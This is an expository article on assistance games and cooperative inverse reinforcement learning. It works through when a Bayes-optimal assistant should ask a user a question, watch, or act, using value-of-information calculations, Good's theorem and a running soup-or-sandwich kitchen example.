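# When a Bayes-optimal assistant asks, watches or acts

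## An assistant that does not know what its user wants

An assistant usually starts with only a partial idea of what its user wants. It can ask, watch what the user does and draw conclusions, or act on its best guess and risk being wrong. One way to choose, from decision theory, is to give the assistant a probability distribution over the things the user might want and have it take whichever action is best for the user on average. Such an assistant needs no separate rule about when to ask. AI researchers usually study it with the assistance game, a cooperative game in which a human and an assistant share a reward function with a parameter that only the human knows.

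*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the game with a human and a robot assistant making a meal together. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish the human wants and 0 if they don't. The assistant does not know which dish that is, and in the original version the human cannot tell it. This restriction is meant to imitate the trouble people have in spelling out what they want. Suppose instead that the assistant can ask "Soup or sandwich?" and the human can answer.

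The sandwich and the soup both need one unit of bread and one of meat, so an assistant that does not know which dish the user wants can still do useful work. Its ignorance starts to matter at the next unit, which should be bread for the sandwich and tomato for the soup. Larger tasks follow the same pattern. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up a Minecraft game in which an assistant and a human player build a house. Digging the foundation takes very little knowledge of the house the player has in mind, while the final decorations take a lot.

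### The game

The definition that most later work uses comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An assistance game is a tuple

$$M=\langle \mathcal S,\ \{\mathcal A_H,\mathcal A_A\},\ T,\ \{\Theta,R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma\rangle .$$

In the kitchen, a state $s\in\mathcal S$ records how much of each ingredient is ready. The human chooses actions from $\mathcal A_H$ and the assistant from $\mathcal A_A$. The transition function $T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_A)$ gives the probability of the next state, and here it only adds up portions. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, {sandwich, soup}, and $R(s,a_H,a_A;\theta)$ is the reward both players receive when the parameter is $\theta$. The prior $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ is the distribution that generates the starting state and the parameter. Both players know this distribution, but only the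 human sees $\theta$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The two players look for the pair of policies with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_{H,t},a_{A,t};\theta)$.

The parameter can be much more complex than a choice between two dishes. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a coding task it could be the set of test cases a program has to pass. In their Minecraft game it is a complete block-by-block plan of the house, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

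In an assistance game, the human and the assistant share one reward function, which is the human's from the start. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older technique of inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour, does not specify what a machine should do with the result. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches a person's morning routine, adopts the inferred reward as its own, and ends up washing its own face and trying to drink the coffee. With the shared reward, the robot would make coffee for the person. Sharing the reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, even though the reward function has no term for teaching or learning.

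Laidlaw and colleagues treat "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" (CIRL) as an early name for assistance games in general, but Hadfield-Menell told Filan that CIRL is a subclass, intended as the simplest base case. It has one person, who knows their own goal, and that goal does not change.

### From a game to a planning problem

What the human should do depends on what the assistant will make of it, and the other way round. The usual way to cut this knot is to fix a user model $\pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta)$, an assumption about how a person with a given $\theta$ would act in a given state. The human then becomes part of the assistant's environment, like an oven with preferences. What remains is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a sequential decision problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. Here the full state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, the assistant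 sees only $s$, and the human's actions serve as its observations. Malik and colleagues write the dynamics as

$$P\big((s',\theta'),a_H\mid(s,\theta),a_A\big)=T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_A)\cdot \mathbb 1[\theta'=\theta]\cdot \pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta).$$

The middle factor is 1 if $\theta$ stays the same and 0 otherwise, because what the human wants does not change partway through. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy is the solution of such a POMDP.

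A solution is a plan with branches. One that Malik and colleagues give for the kitchen runs: prepare meat now; if the human meanwhile prepares bread, add a second slice; if the human prepares tomatoes, add another batch; if the human has also prepared meat, do nothing. (The last branch looks lazy, but two units of meat have already ruined both recipes.)

A fixed user model leaves out the possibility that the human plans around the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. A human with $\theta=0.49$ slightly prefers staples and, acting alone, would make two of them, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But an assistant that sees two staples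 will infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each, the assistant makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Giving up 0.02 at the start therefore raises the total by about four. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a person who ignores the assistant does so only when $\theta$ is exactly one half.

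Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the full game, in which the human is also strategic, reduces to a POMDP too. Its hidden state space is no larger, with size $|\mathcal S|\cdot|\Theta|$, but it has more actions, because each one specifies a move for the assistant and a rule for what the human would do under every possible $\theta$. The kitchen without questions has four moves per player and two dishes, which makes $4^2\cdot 4=64$ actions instead of four, and the number grows exponentially with the size of $\Theta$. The reduction also implies that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about $\theta$, so the assistant doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief.

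### How the belief moves

The belief $b(\theta)$ is the assistant's probability distribution over reward parameters. After the human does $a_H$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{\pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\vartheta\in\Theta}\pi_H(a_H\mid s,\vartheta)\,b(\vartheta)} .$$

The assistant updates on an answer $r$ to a question $q$ in the same way, with the probability $\Pr(r\mid q,\theta)$ of that answer in place of $\pi_H$. If the assistant hears the wrong dish one time in twenty, because the user misspeaks or it mishears, then the reply "soup" raises its probability that the user wants soup from 0.5 to 0.95.

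Actions tend to be weaker evidence. Suppose the human starts from an empty counter and picks, with equal chance, any ingredient the desired dish needs. Someone who wants the sandwich reaches for bread half the time, and someone who wants soup does so a third of the time. If the assistant initially considers the two dishes equally likely, seeing the human reach for bread raises the probability of the sandwich only to 0.6. Seeing them reach for a tomato would show which dish they want, if people never reach for the wrong thing. To allow for mistakes, researchers often use a Boltzmann model, in which $\pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta)\propto\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a_H;\theta))$. Here $Q$ is the long-run value of the action to a person with parameter $\theta$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the better action. At $\beta=0$ they act at random and the assistant learns nothing from their actions.

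Assuming a more rational human does not always make the assistant learn faster. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a robot and a human build one of two Tetris shapes out of blocks. At one point, a sideways block is the only good move for the first shape, while a sideways block and an upward one are equally good for the second, an L. If the robot assumes that the human is perfectly rational and ignores the robot, a sideways block has likelihood 1 under the first shape and 1/2 under the L. Seeing one therefore raises a prior $b$ on the first shape to $2b/(1+b)$, which is still below one half if $b$ was below one third. In that case the robot goes on to build the L, and the human has no move that would stop it.

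The robot can escape this trap with a different user model. A person who wants the L and knows that the robot is drawing conclusions has reason to build upward, because only the L requires it. A robot that expects this can treat a sideways block as evidence for the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games this kind of reasoning identifies the goal after a single step. But real people may not be sending signals, and earlier critics have worried that such robots are more sensitive to errors in the user model. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even when the model is wrong, the robot responds more readily to what the person does, which leaves the person with more control. That control is an advantage, but the robot may still infer the wrong goal.

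### Questions have no special status

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, puts questions and decisions into a single set of actions and lets one value function rank them. A decision $d$ ends the process and yields its expected utility under the current belief, $EU(d,b)$. A question yields nothing directly. It changes the belief, and the process goes on from there. With the cost of a question written as a positive number $c(q)$, the value of holding belief $b$ is

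$$V(b)=\max\Big\{\max_d EU(d,b),\ \ \max_q\Big[-c(q)+\gamma\sum_r \Pr(r\mid q,b)\,V(b_r)\Big]\Big\},$$

where $b_r$ is the belief after answer $r$. No term in this expression pays for learning as such. A question can win only because some answer would lead to a better decision later on, and if every possible answer would end in the same dish, asking is a pure loss.

The kitchen example needs a slightly longer list of actions, since cooking one ingredient does not end the game. The assistant must be able to ask "Soup or sandwich?", the human must be able to reply, and the user model has to cover the replies too. The assistant can already watch by preparing nothing. Often it can watch while it works, preparing the meat and seeing what the human picks up meanwhile. Ordinary work can also draw out information without a question, even when the assistant makes a mistake. In one episode that Laidlaw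 and colleagues show, the assistant builds the walls of a house too high, the player breaks one block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks.

Some work in human–robot interaction, mentioned by Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, bases the robot's choices on information gain about the user's goals. This can favour a question whose answer would not change what the robot does. The standard way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, may instead lead to too few questions. It rewards responses that human raters approve of, and Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it discourages clarifying questions when raters judge one turn at a time, because they rate the question before seeing the better answer it makes possible.

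Boutilier includes in the cost of a question the mental burden on the user, the computation needed to arrive at an answer, the time it takes to process the question, and "many other factors". The model already accounts for the delay through discounting. With $\gamma=0.95$, a soup that arrives one step later is worth 0.95 of a soup now, and asking a question uses a step the assistant could have spent cooking. The designer has to add the other costs by hand, in the same units as the value of the meal. If the right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, a cost of 0.05 means that the user would accept a five-percentage-point higher chance of the wrong dish to avoid the question. Boutilier keeps the cost of each question constant for simplicity but notes that it could reasonably vary with what the user wants. Without this added cost, the assistant will ask whenever it expects an answer to improve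 the meal by even slightly more than the delay takes away, which is more often than the user would like.

### Where the model comes from

The value-of-information calculation predates work on assistants. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out to use utility and subjective probability to determine whether further sampling would be worth its cost. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* credits them with measuring information by the expected rise in utility from learning it before choosing, and traces a second measure, the most one should pay for the information, to Ronald Howard's work later in the 1960s. In those problems the unknown was typically a fact about the world. In work on preference elicitation it became the user's utility function, and Boutilier treated the choice of questions as a sequential problem. Fern and colleagues then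 studied assistants that help a person who is already working toward a hidden goal, and modeled the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled the person as a player in a game with the assistant, which gave the person an incentive to teach it.

### What "Bayes-optimal" takes for granted

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward under the assistant's prior over $\theta$ and its model of how $\theta$ produces the user's actions and answers. The assistant is given both at the start, and the policy is not guaranteed to be optimal for a user who does not fit them.

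Errors in the prior can be permanent. If the human wants a salad and the prior gives salad probability zero, that probability stays zero whatever the human does, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell (2021) proves in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a robot that takes orders will keep making suboptimal choices with positive probability indefinitely if its model of the person's preferences omits something the person cares about. A prior that gives what the human wants a low but nonzero probability does less harm, since enough informative evidence will correct it.

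Errors in the user model are harder to spot, because the assistant keeps updating and can become very confident. Hadfield-Menell analyses a setting in which the human uses actions purely as a code for their wishes. The pair can then learn as well as is possible, but performance can be arbitrarily bad if the assistant decodes the actions using a different scheme from the human's. Laidlaw and colleagues note that past work mostly used simulated humans built by planning or reinforcement learning, which can differ considerably from real people. They also worked on human models that learn from recorded play.

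The standard game also holds $\theta$ fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes this by letting the human's preference change between rounds of a repeated game. The whole sequence of preferences must still be set before play begins, and the paper proves fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when preferences can adapt to what has happened in the game.

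## When one question is worth its cost

Take the smallest version of the problem: the assistant may ask one question, and then it has to act. It has a belief $b$ over the reward parameter $\theta$ and a choice of decisions $d$, each worth $R(d,\theta)$ to the user. If it acts at once, the best it can expect is

$$V_{\text{act}}(b)=\max_d\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,R(d,\theta).$$

If it asks first, it hears some answer $r$, moves to the belief $b_r$, and takes whichever decision is best by then. The value of information is the expected difference:

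$$\mathrm{VoI}(b)=\sum_r \Pr(r\mid b)\,V_{\text{act}}(b_r)-V_{\text{act}}(b).$$

If the question costs $c$, asking is better than acting exactly when $\mathrm{VoI}(b)>c$. Boutilier's equation reduces to this when there is time for only one question and there is no discounting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "value of information" for the first term alone, then compares that term, minus costs, with the value of acting, which leads to the same choice.

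### Two dishes and a price

Return to the kitchen, with higher stakes. The user wants either a sandwich or soup. The right dish is worth 10 and the wrong one −10, because it uses up the ingredients. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the sandwich. Making the sandwich then has an expected reward of $10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$, and making soup has the negative of that, so

$$V_{\text{act}}(p)=|20p-10|=10-20\min(p,1-p).$$

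Suppose the user always answers "Soup or sandwich?" truthfully and the assistant always hears correctly. After the answer, the assistant makes the right dish and gets 10. The value of asking is therefore $20\min(p,1-p)$, which is the chance that the assistant would have made the wrong dish without asking, times the 20-point difference between the right dish and the wrong one. At $c=2$, it should ask when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. At $p=0.95$, the answer is worth only 1, so the assistant should make the sandwich without asking, even though this will be the wrong dish for one user in twenty.

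The cost matters only relative to those 20 points. If the right dish were worth 0.5 and the wrong one −0.5, an answer would be worth at most 0.5, so the assistant would not ask at a cost of 2, even at $p=0.5$.

A safe alternative also makes the question less valuable. If a cheese plate worth 4 to every user is available, the assistant can get 4 without asking at $p=0.5$, so the truthful answer is worth 6 instead of 10. If the cheese plate is worth 8 or more, no value of $p$ justifies a question that costs 2.

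A truthful answer here reveals $\theta$ completely, so its value is the value of perfect information. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives Ronald Howard's description of this value as the reward a decision maker would give up to have a clairvoyant settle the matter. No question about $\theta$ can be worth more, because an assistant that already knew $\theta$ could generate the user's answer from its user model and would learn nothing from hearing the real one. The assistant can therefore compare this value with the cost of asking before it composes a question. At $p=0.93$ perfect information is worth 1.4, so at a cost of 2 no question about the dish is worth asking, however it is worded.

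### When the answer may be wrong

Now let the answer be correct with probability $q$, whichever dish the user wants, with $q$ at least one half. An assistant that makes whatever dish it hears is right with probability $q$ and expects $20q-10$. An assistant that ignores the answer and makes the likelier dish expects $20\max(p,1-p)-10$. Once it has asked, it can do whichever is better, so the answer is worth

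$$\mathrm{VoI}=20\,\big(q-\max(p,1-p)\big)$$

when this is positive, and zero otherwise. At $q=0.8$ and $c=2$, the assistant should ask only when $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. At $p=0.5$ the answer is worth 6, down from 10. If answers are right no more than 60% of the time, asking is never worth 2.

At $p=0.75$, which is outside that range, the assistant expects to hear "sandwich" with probability 0.65, which would raise $p$ to 0.92, and "soup" with probability 0.35, which would lower it to 0.43. It would switch dishes if it heard "soup", but the switch would be only slightly better than staying with the sandwich, so the answer is worth 1, half its cost. At $p=0.85$, even the reply "soup" leaves the sandwich more likely than not, at 0.59. The assistant would make the sandwich either way, so the answer is worth nothing.

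### Why the value is never negative

In the kitchen example, the value of an answer falls to zero but no lower. An answer never has negative value for a single decision maker who maximises expected utility, however poor the question. The usual reference is a short 1967 note by I. J. Good, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Good wanted to explain why a rational person should collect free evidence instead of ignoring it. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out Good's proof, which depends on the order of two operations.

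Take $p=0.75$ and $q=0.8$ again, and split each dish's expected reward by the answer the assistant would hear. The cases in which it hears "sandwich" contribute 5.5 to the expected reward of making a sandwich and −5.5 to that of making soup. The cases in which it hears "soup" contribute −0.5 and 0.5. An assistant that acts now has to choose one dish for all cases, so it adds first and then takes the maximum: the sandwich gives $5.5-0.5=5$. An assistant that asks can choose a dish separately for each answer, so it takes the maxima first and then adds them: $5.5+0.5=6$. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. In general,

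$$\sum_r\max_d g(r,d)\ \ge\ \max_d\sum_r g(r,d),\qquad g(r,d)=\sum_\theta \Pr(r\mid\theta)\,b(\theta)\,R(d,\theta).$$

The left side is the expected reward of asking first, and the right side is $V_{\text{act}}(b)$.

A second proof gives a better picture of where the value comes from. For any fixed decision, expected reward is a linear function of the belief: in the kitchen, making the sandwich gives the straight line $20p-10$. $V_{\text{act}}$ is the highest of these lines at each point, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, meaning that a chord between two points on it never passes below it. Next, the belief cannot drift on average. Weighting each posterior by the probability of the answer that produces it gives back the prior:

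$$\sum_r\Pr(r\mid b)\,b_r(\theta)=\sum_r\Pr(r\mid\theta)\,b(\theta)=b(\theta).$$

At $p=0.75$, the two posteriors average to $0.65\times0.923+0.35\times0.429=0.75$. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

$$\mathbb E_r\big[V_{\text{act}}(b_r)\big]\ \ge\ V_{\text{act}}\big(\mathbb E_r[b_r]\big)=V_{\text{act}}(b),$$

and the value of information is at least zero. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate the theorem in this form for an assistant that chooses between a clarifying question and a final action.

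The idea is older than Good's note. Ramsey proved a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages first printed in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

The theorem is about the average over answers, and a single answer can still lower the assistant's expected reward. At $p=0.75$, hearing "soup" lowers it from 5 to about 1.4. If the user wanted the sandwich and misspoke, the assistant will now make the wrong dish, which it would not have done without asking. The gains in the other cases outweigh this loss.

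### What the proof assumes

The assistant needs a precise probability for each $\theta$, a reward for each decision under each $\theta$, and a finite set of decisions so that a best one exists. Its choice of dish must not be evidence about what the user wants. L. J. Savage's decision theory, which Good used, separates acts from states of the world in this way.

The assistant must also update by Bayes' rule, make the best decision under the new belief, and expect in advance that it will do both. Skyrms makes the last condition explicit with the example of a "compulsive loser", who learns correctly from the evidence but then picks the worst act available, and so has good reason to avoid information.

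Good's theorem assumes that asking changes only the assistant's belief. The same dishes must still be available after the answer, with the same values, and nobody else may change their behaviour because the assistant asked. Skyrms illustrates a failure with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether it is dry, Costello says yes, he lit it earlier to make sure, so the test has used up the match. The theorem also covers only free information, so its calculation excludes any cost of asking. The result can fail without these conditions. Schwarz attacks the theorem's presuppositions in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, and Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it does not carry over to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories.

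Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989), extends Good's argument to cases where the assistant is not certain of what it learned and the evidence only shifts its probabilities, as with a half-heard reply. Skyrms makes no assumptions about the event that changes the belief, and requires only that the person's current probabilities treat the coming change as genuine learning. That condition makes the expected posterior equal the prior, which is all that is needed to apply Jensen's inequality.

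The guarantee also holds only under the assistant's own user model, which supplies the answer probabilities. If the assistant believes answers are 80% reliable but they are really 50% reliable, then at $p=0.65$ it expects to gain 3 from asking but loses 3 on average. Both figures exclude the question's cost.

Real assistants also cannot search every possible action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues analyze an assistant that samples $K$ candidate actions after hearing the answer and takes the best of them. Suppose rewards lie within a range of width $D$, and each candidate independently has at least probability $1-\delta$ of coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best action. The expected loss from imperfect search is then at most $\varepsilon+(D-\varepsilon)\delta^K$. In the kitchen $D=20$. If each candidate has a 0.8 probability of being exactly right, the expected loss is at most 4 with one candidate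 and 0.16 with three. An answer worth 3 to an assistant that always finds the best action is therefore sure to help with three candidates, but may not with one. An assistant gains nothing from an answer that doesn't affect its action.

### When the value is exactly zero

The inequality is strict unless the same decision is best after every possible answer. In the kitchen example, the graph of $V_{\text{act}}$ is a V with straight arms and its corner at $p=0.5$, so an answer adds value only if the possible posteriors fall on both sides of the corner. At $p=0.85$ and $q=0.8$, the posteriors are 0.96 and 0.59. Both lie on the sandwich arm, so the expected value of $V_{\text{act}}$ after the answer equals its value at $p=0.85$.

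Ramsey considered a problem in which the decision maker can adjust some quantity continuously. The value function then has no straight stretches, so any relevant information has positive value. Suppose the user wants either no chilli in the soup ($\theta=0$) or a full measure ($\theta=1$), and the assistant can add any amount $x$ in between, for a reward of $10-20(x-\theta)^2$. The best amount is $x=p$, where $p$ is now the probability that the user wants a full measure, and a truthful answer is worth $20p(1-p)$. At $p=0.85$, an 80% reliable answer is worth about 0.57 rather than zero, because each reply changes the amount of chilli a little, but this is still too little to justify a cost of 2. Many questions that would be worthless in a choice between a few distinct actions are worth only very little when the action is finely adjustable.

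### Information gain measures something else

A common alternative is to ask the question that reduces uncertainty most. Entropy, $H(b)=-\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log b(\theta)$, measures how spread out a belief is. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in entropy, $H(b)-\sum_r\Pr(r\mid b)H(b_r)$. Like the value of information, it is never negative, but it does not depend on rewards.

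Suppose each user also has a favourite spice, equally likely to be any of sixteen, and the kitchen has none of them. Asking which spice it is removes four bits of uncertainty about what the user wants, but the answer cannot change what the assistant makes, so the question is worth nothing. A truthful answer to the dish question at $p=0.89$ removes only half a bit, since the assistant was already fairly sure. But one time in nine it saves the assistant from making the wrong dish, so the question is worth 2.2, just above its cost.

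| Question | Probability of sandwich | Information gain (bits) | Value of information | Ask at a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, truthful answer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10 | Yes |
| Dish, truthful answer | 0.89 | 0.50 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Dish, 80% reliable answer | 0.50 | 0.28 | 6 | Yes |
| Dish, 80% reliable answer | 0.75 | 0.21 | 1 | No |
| Dish, 80% reliable answer | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | No |
| Favourite spice, truthful answer | any | 4.00 | 0 | No |

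Questions with the same information gain can also differ in value. Suppose a third of users want the sandwich, a third want soup, and a third don't care, with either dish worth 0 to them. "Do you mind which?" and "Do you particularly want a sandwich?" each remove 0.92 bits of uncertainty, because each separates one third of users from the rest. The first identifies the users who don't care but leaves the other two groups evenly balanced, so it is worth nothing to an assistant that has to act right after the answer. The second identifies the users who want a sandwich. If the answer is yes, the assistant makes a sandwich and gets 10. If it is no, the assistant makes soup and expects 5. This makes the second question worth 6.7.

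In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that gathers food for a person and has only four moves. It can ask the person to rate any of the foods it could collect, which are a cherry, a pear, an apple and corn. Only two routes could turn out to be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function equally well asks about all four foods.

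Lindner and colleagues' remedy keeps information gain but changes its target. Among the plans that could plausibly be optimal, the robot finds the two whose difference in reward is most uncertain, then asks the question expected to give the most information about that difference. They considered targeting the identity of the best plan instead, but that is hard to compute and would waste questions on distinguishing plans that are almost equally good. Their method still leaves out the reward lost by asking, which has to be compared with the reward gained.

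### Thresholds on uncertainty

Another common rule is to keep asking until uncertainty falls below a threshold. With two dishes and truthful answers, this rule can match the right one exactly, because asking whenever entropy exceeds 0.47 bits is the same as asking when $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. But 0.47 is correct only for a cost of 2, stakes of 20 and perfect answers. With answers that are 80% reliable, the correct threshold is 0.88 bits, and for the spice no threshold is correct. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this rule and an information-gain rule against their own value-of-information method, REVOIR, which generally did as well or better with fewer questions.

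Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, tested an uncertainty rule in a different setting, where a learning agent could ask a language model, at a cost, for advice on its next action. They point out that an agent may not need advice in a new situation if every plausible estimate favours the same action, while in a familiar one a small doubt may still affect which action is best. In their simulated navigation tasks, the agent that asked when uncertain did worse than one that never asked. It was uncertain in nearly every state, so it asked almost constantly, and bad advice overrode a policy that was improving by itself. This happened partly because the agent used the answers badly, whereas Good's theorem assumes that answers are used well.

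Their own agent asked only when a cautious estimate of the advice's value exceeded the cost of asking. On one task, its average return was about 0.03 higher than with never asking, and it made about 80 calls to the language model, compared with about 3,400 for constant asking. On the other task, it gained nothing. Making the same number of calls early in training, without estimating the advice's value, worked equally well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for asking rarely than for this way of choosing when to ask.

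### How the two measures are related

Information gain does limit how much a question can be worth. Wei proves for sequential problems that the advantage from updating on the next observation is at most $\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\,IG}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $IG$ is the information gain in nats, the unit that comes with natural logarithms. For a single decision the same argument gives

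$$\mathrm{VoI}\le R_{\max}\sqrt{2\,IG}.$$

A truthful answer at $p=0.5$ provides 0.69 nats of information, which caps its value at 11.8; its actual value is 10. The spice question has a cap of 23.5 but a value of 0. So an answer that carries almost no information is worth almost nothing, but a very informative answer may also be worth nothing.

For one particular reward, the two measures coincide. Suppose that instead of cooking, the assistant has to state a probability for each $\theta$, and receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Its best policy is to report its actual belief $b$, which earns an expected

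$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log b(\theta)=-H(b).$$

Putting $-H$ in place of $V_{\text{act}}$ turns the value of information into

$$\sum_r\Pr(r\mid b)\big(-H(b_r)\big)-\big(-H(b)\big)=H(b)-\sum_r\Pr(r\mid b)\,H(b_r),$$

which is the information gain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues derive the same result by replacing the task reward in their method with $\log b(\theta)$, with costs set to zero and with actions that bring no information of their own. An assistant that maximises information gain therefore behaves as if its job were to forecast what the user wants. For a forecaster the spice question is excellent. A cook needs only enough of the forecast to choose a dish.

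### What an information bonus costs

Some agents add a bonus for information to the expected reward. In the kitchen, suppose the bonus is one point of reward per bit. The range in which the assistant asks the truthful dish question then widens from 0.1–0.9 to about 0.08–0.92. Each extra question loses at most 0.4 points, because near the new edges the answer adds 1.6 points and asking subtracts 2. The spice question's four-point bonus makes it look better than acting, so the assistant asks it and loses the full 2 points.

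Most of the theory of such bonuses comes from active inference, an approach with roots in neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions by a single score that combines preferred outcomes with expected information gain. The agents in these results learn about their surroundings by acting and never question a user, so the results are about the bonus itself and apply only indirectly to assistants. They measure the harm from the bonus as regret, the total reward an agent loses over time compared with an optimal policy.

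Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, multiply the information gain by a curiosity coefficient $\beta$ and prove an upper bound on regret. One term in the bound is the largest $\beta$ used times the most information the agent could gather in the available steps, so the guarantee weakens as $\beta$ grows. The proof also requires $\beta$ to be large enough that, at every step, some available action's information gain times $\beta$ makes up for its expected regret. Below that level, the agent may keep choosing actions that look good now and never find out that it is wrong. Li and colleagues show that this condition is sufficient for the guarantee, but not that an agent below it must fail.

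In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) also prove lower bounds, which make a stronger case against the plain bonus. Their agents learn how an unknown environment responds to their actions over many episodes. After $N$ tries of an action, the error in its estimated value shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, while the information gained from another try shrinks like $1/N$. After 10,000 tries, these factors are a hundredth and a ten-thousandth. The bonus soon becomes too small to cover the remaining error. An agent that has been unlucky with the best action can then abandon it permanently, and this happens with constant probability. If the weight on the bonus stays fixed, expected regret grows linearly with the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode does not shrink to zero.

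The same kind of bonus can also make an agent too curious. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a case in which the agent already knows the rewards and how its situation will change, but not which observations each situation produces. It prefers a worse action because that action yields many different observations. If there are enough of them to keep it curious, its regret again grows linearly. This case resembles the spice question, except that the agent has something new to learn about each day.

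Scaling the square root of the information gain by the range of possible values corrects the mismatch in rates. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of time, but this guarantee is no better than that of a standard method that uses the uncertainty in the value itself. Kandemir and Çelikok conclude that under a fixed reward, information seeking hurts without this correction and doesn't help with it. It does help when someone picks new goals in response to the data the agent has collected, because estimates tailored to one goal can then mislead, while information about the environment remains useful for all of them.

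Wei is more favourable to the bonus for an agent that plans badly. A planner that acts as though it will learn nothing from future observations assigns no value to actions whose only benefit is information, and a bonus can supply the missing value. Wei proves a smaller upper bound on the loss with the bonus than without it. The proof assumes that every step provides at least 2 nats of information, which for a question requires at least eight possible answers. A question with two answers, such as "Soup or sandwich?", can provide at most 0.69 nats. The proof also assumes that the rewards at stake outweigh the information. Even when both assumptions hold, a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller loss.

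A planner that already takes future answers into account doesn't need a bonus, because its expected reward includes the value of those answers and a bonus would count that value twice. Wei makes this point about a newer form of active inference whose agents do anticipate their own updating. Their planning would match the Bayes-optimal policy if not for the bonus, which can distract them from the task unless the task rewards are large enough.

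## Choosing when to ask over many steps

The rule for a single question assumes that the assistant must act as soon as it hears the answer. In most tasks it has more freedom than that. It can work for a while and ask later, ask several questions, or find out what the user wants from what the user does. To compare such plans, the assistant needs the Bellman equation over beliefs:

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\Big\{\bar R(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_o\Pr(o\mid s,b,a)\,V(s_o,b_o)\Big\}.$$

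Here $\bar R(s,a,b)$ is the immediate reward the assistant expects from action $a$ under belief $b$, minus the cost of asking if $a$ is a question. The observation $o$ is whatever the assistant sees next, such as an answer or the human's next move, and $s_o$ and $b_o$ are the state and belief that follow. Boutilier's equation is the special case with no state, in which every action is either a question or a final decision.

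Information gathered now raises later reward through $b_o$ in the last term. Suppose the next state is $s'$ whatever the assistant observes. What it learns then adds

$$\gamma\Big(\sum_o\Pr(o\mid s,b,a)\,V(s',b_o)-V(s',b)\Big),$$

which is the value of information again, with $V$ in place of $V_{\text{act}}$. It is still never negative, because $V$ is convex too. But $V$ also takes account of what the assistant will learn anyway and of the questions it can still ask. A myopic rule, which uses $V_{\text{act}}$ here, ignores both. As a result, it can ask too early, or fail to ask when it should.

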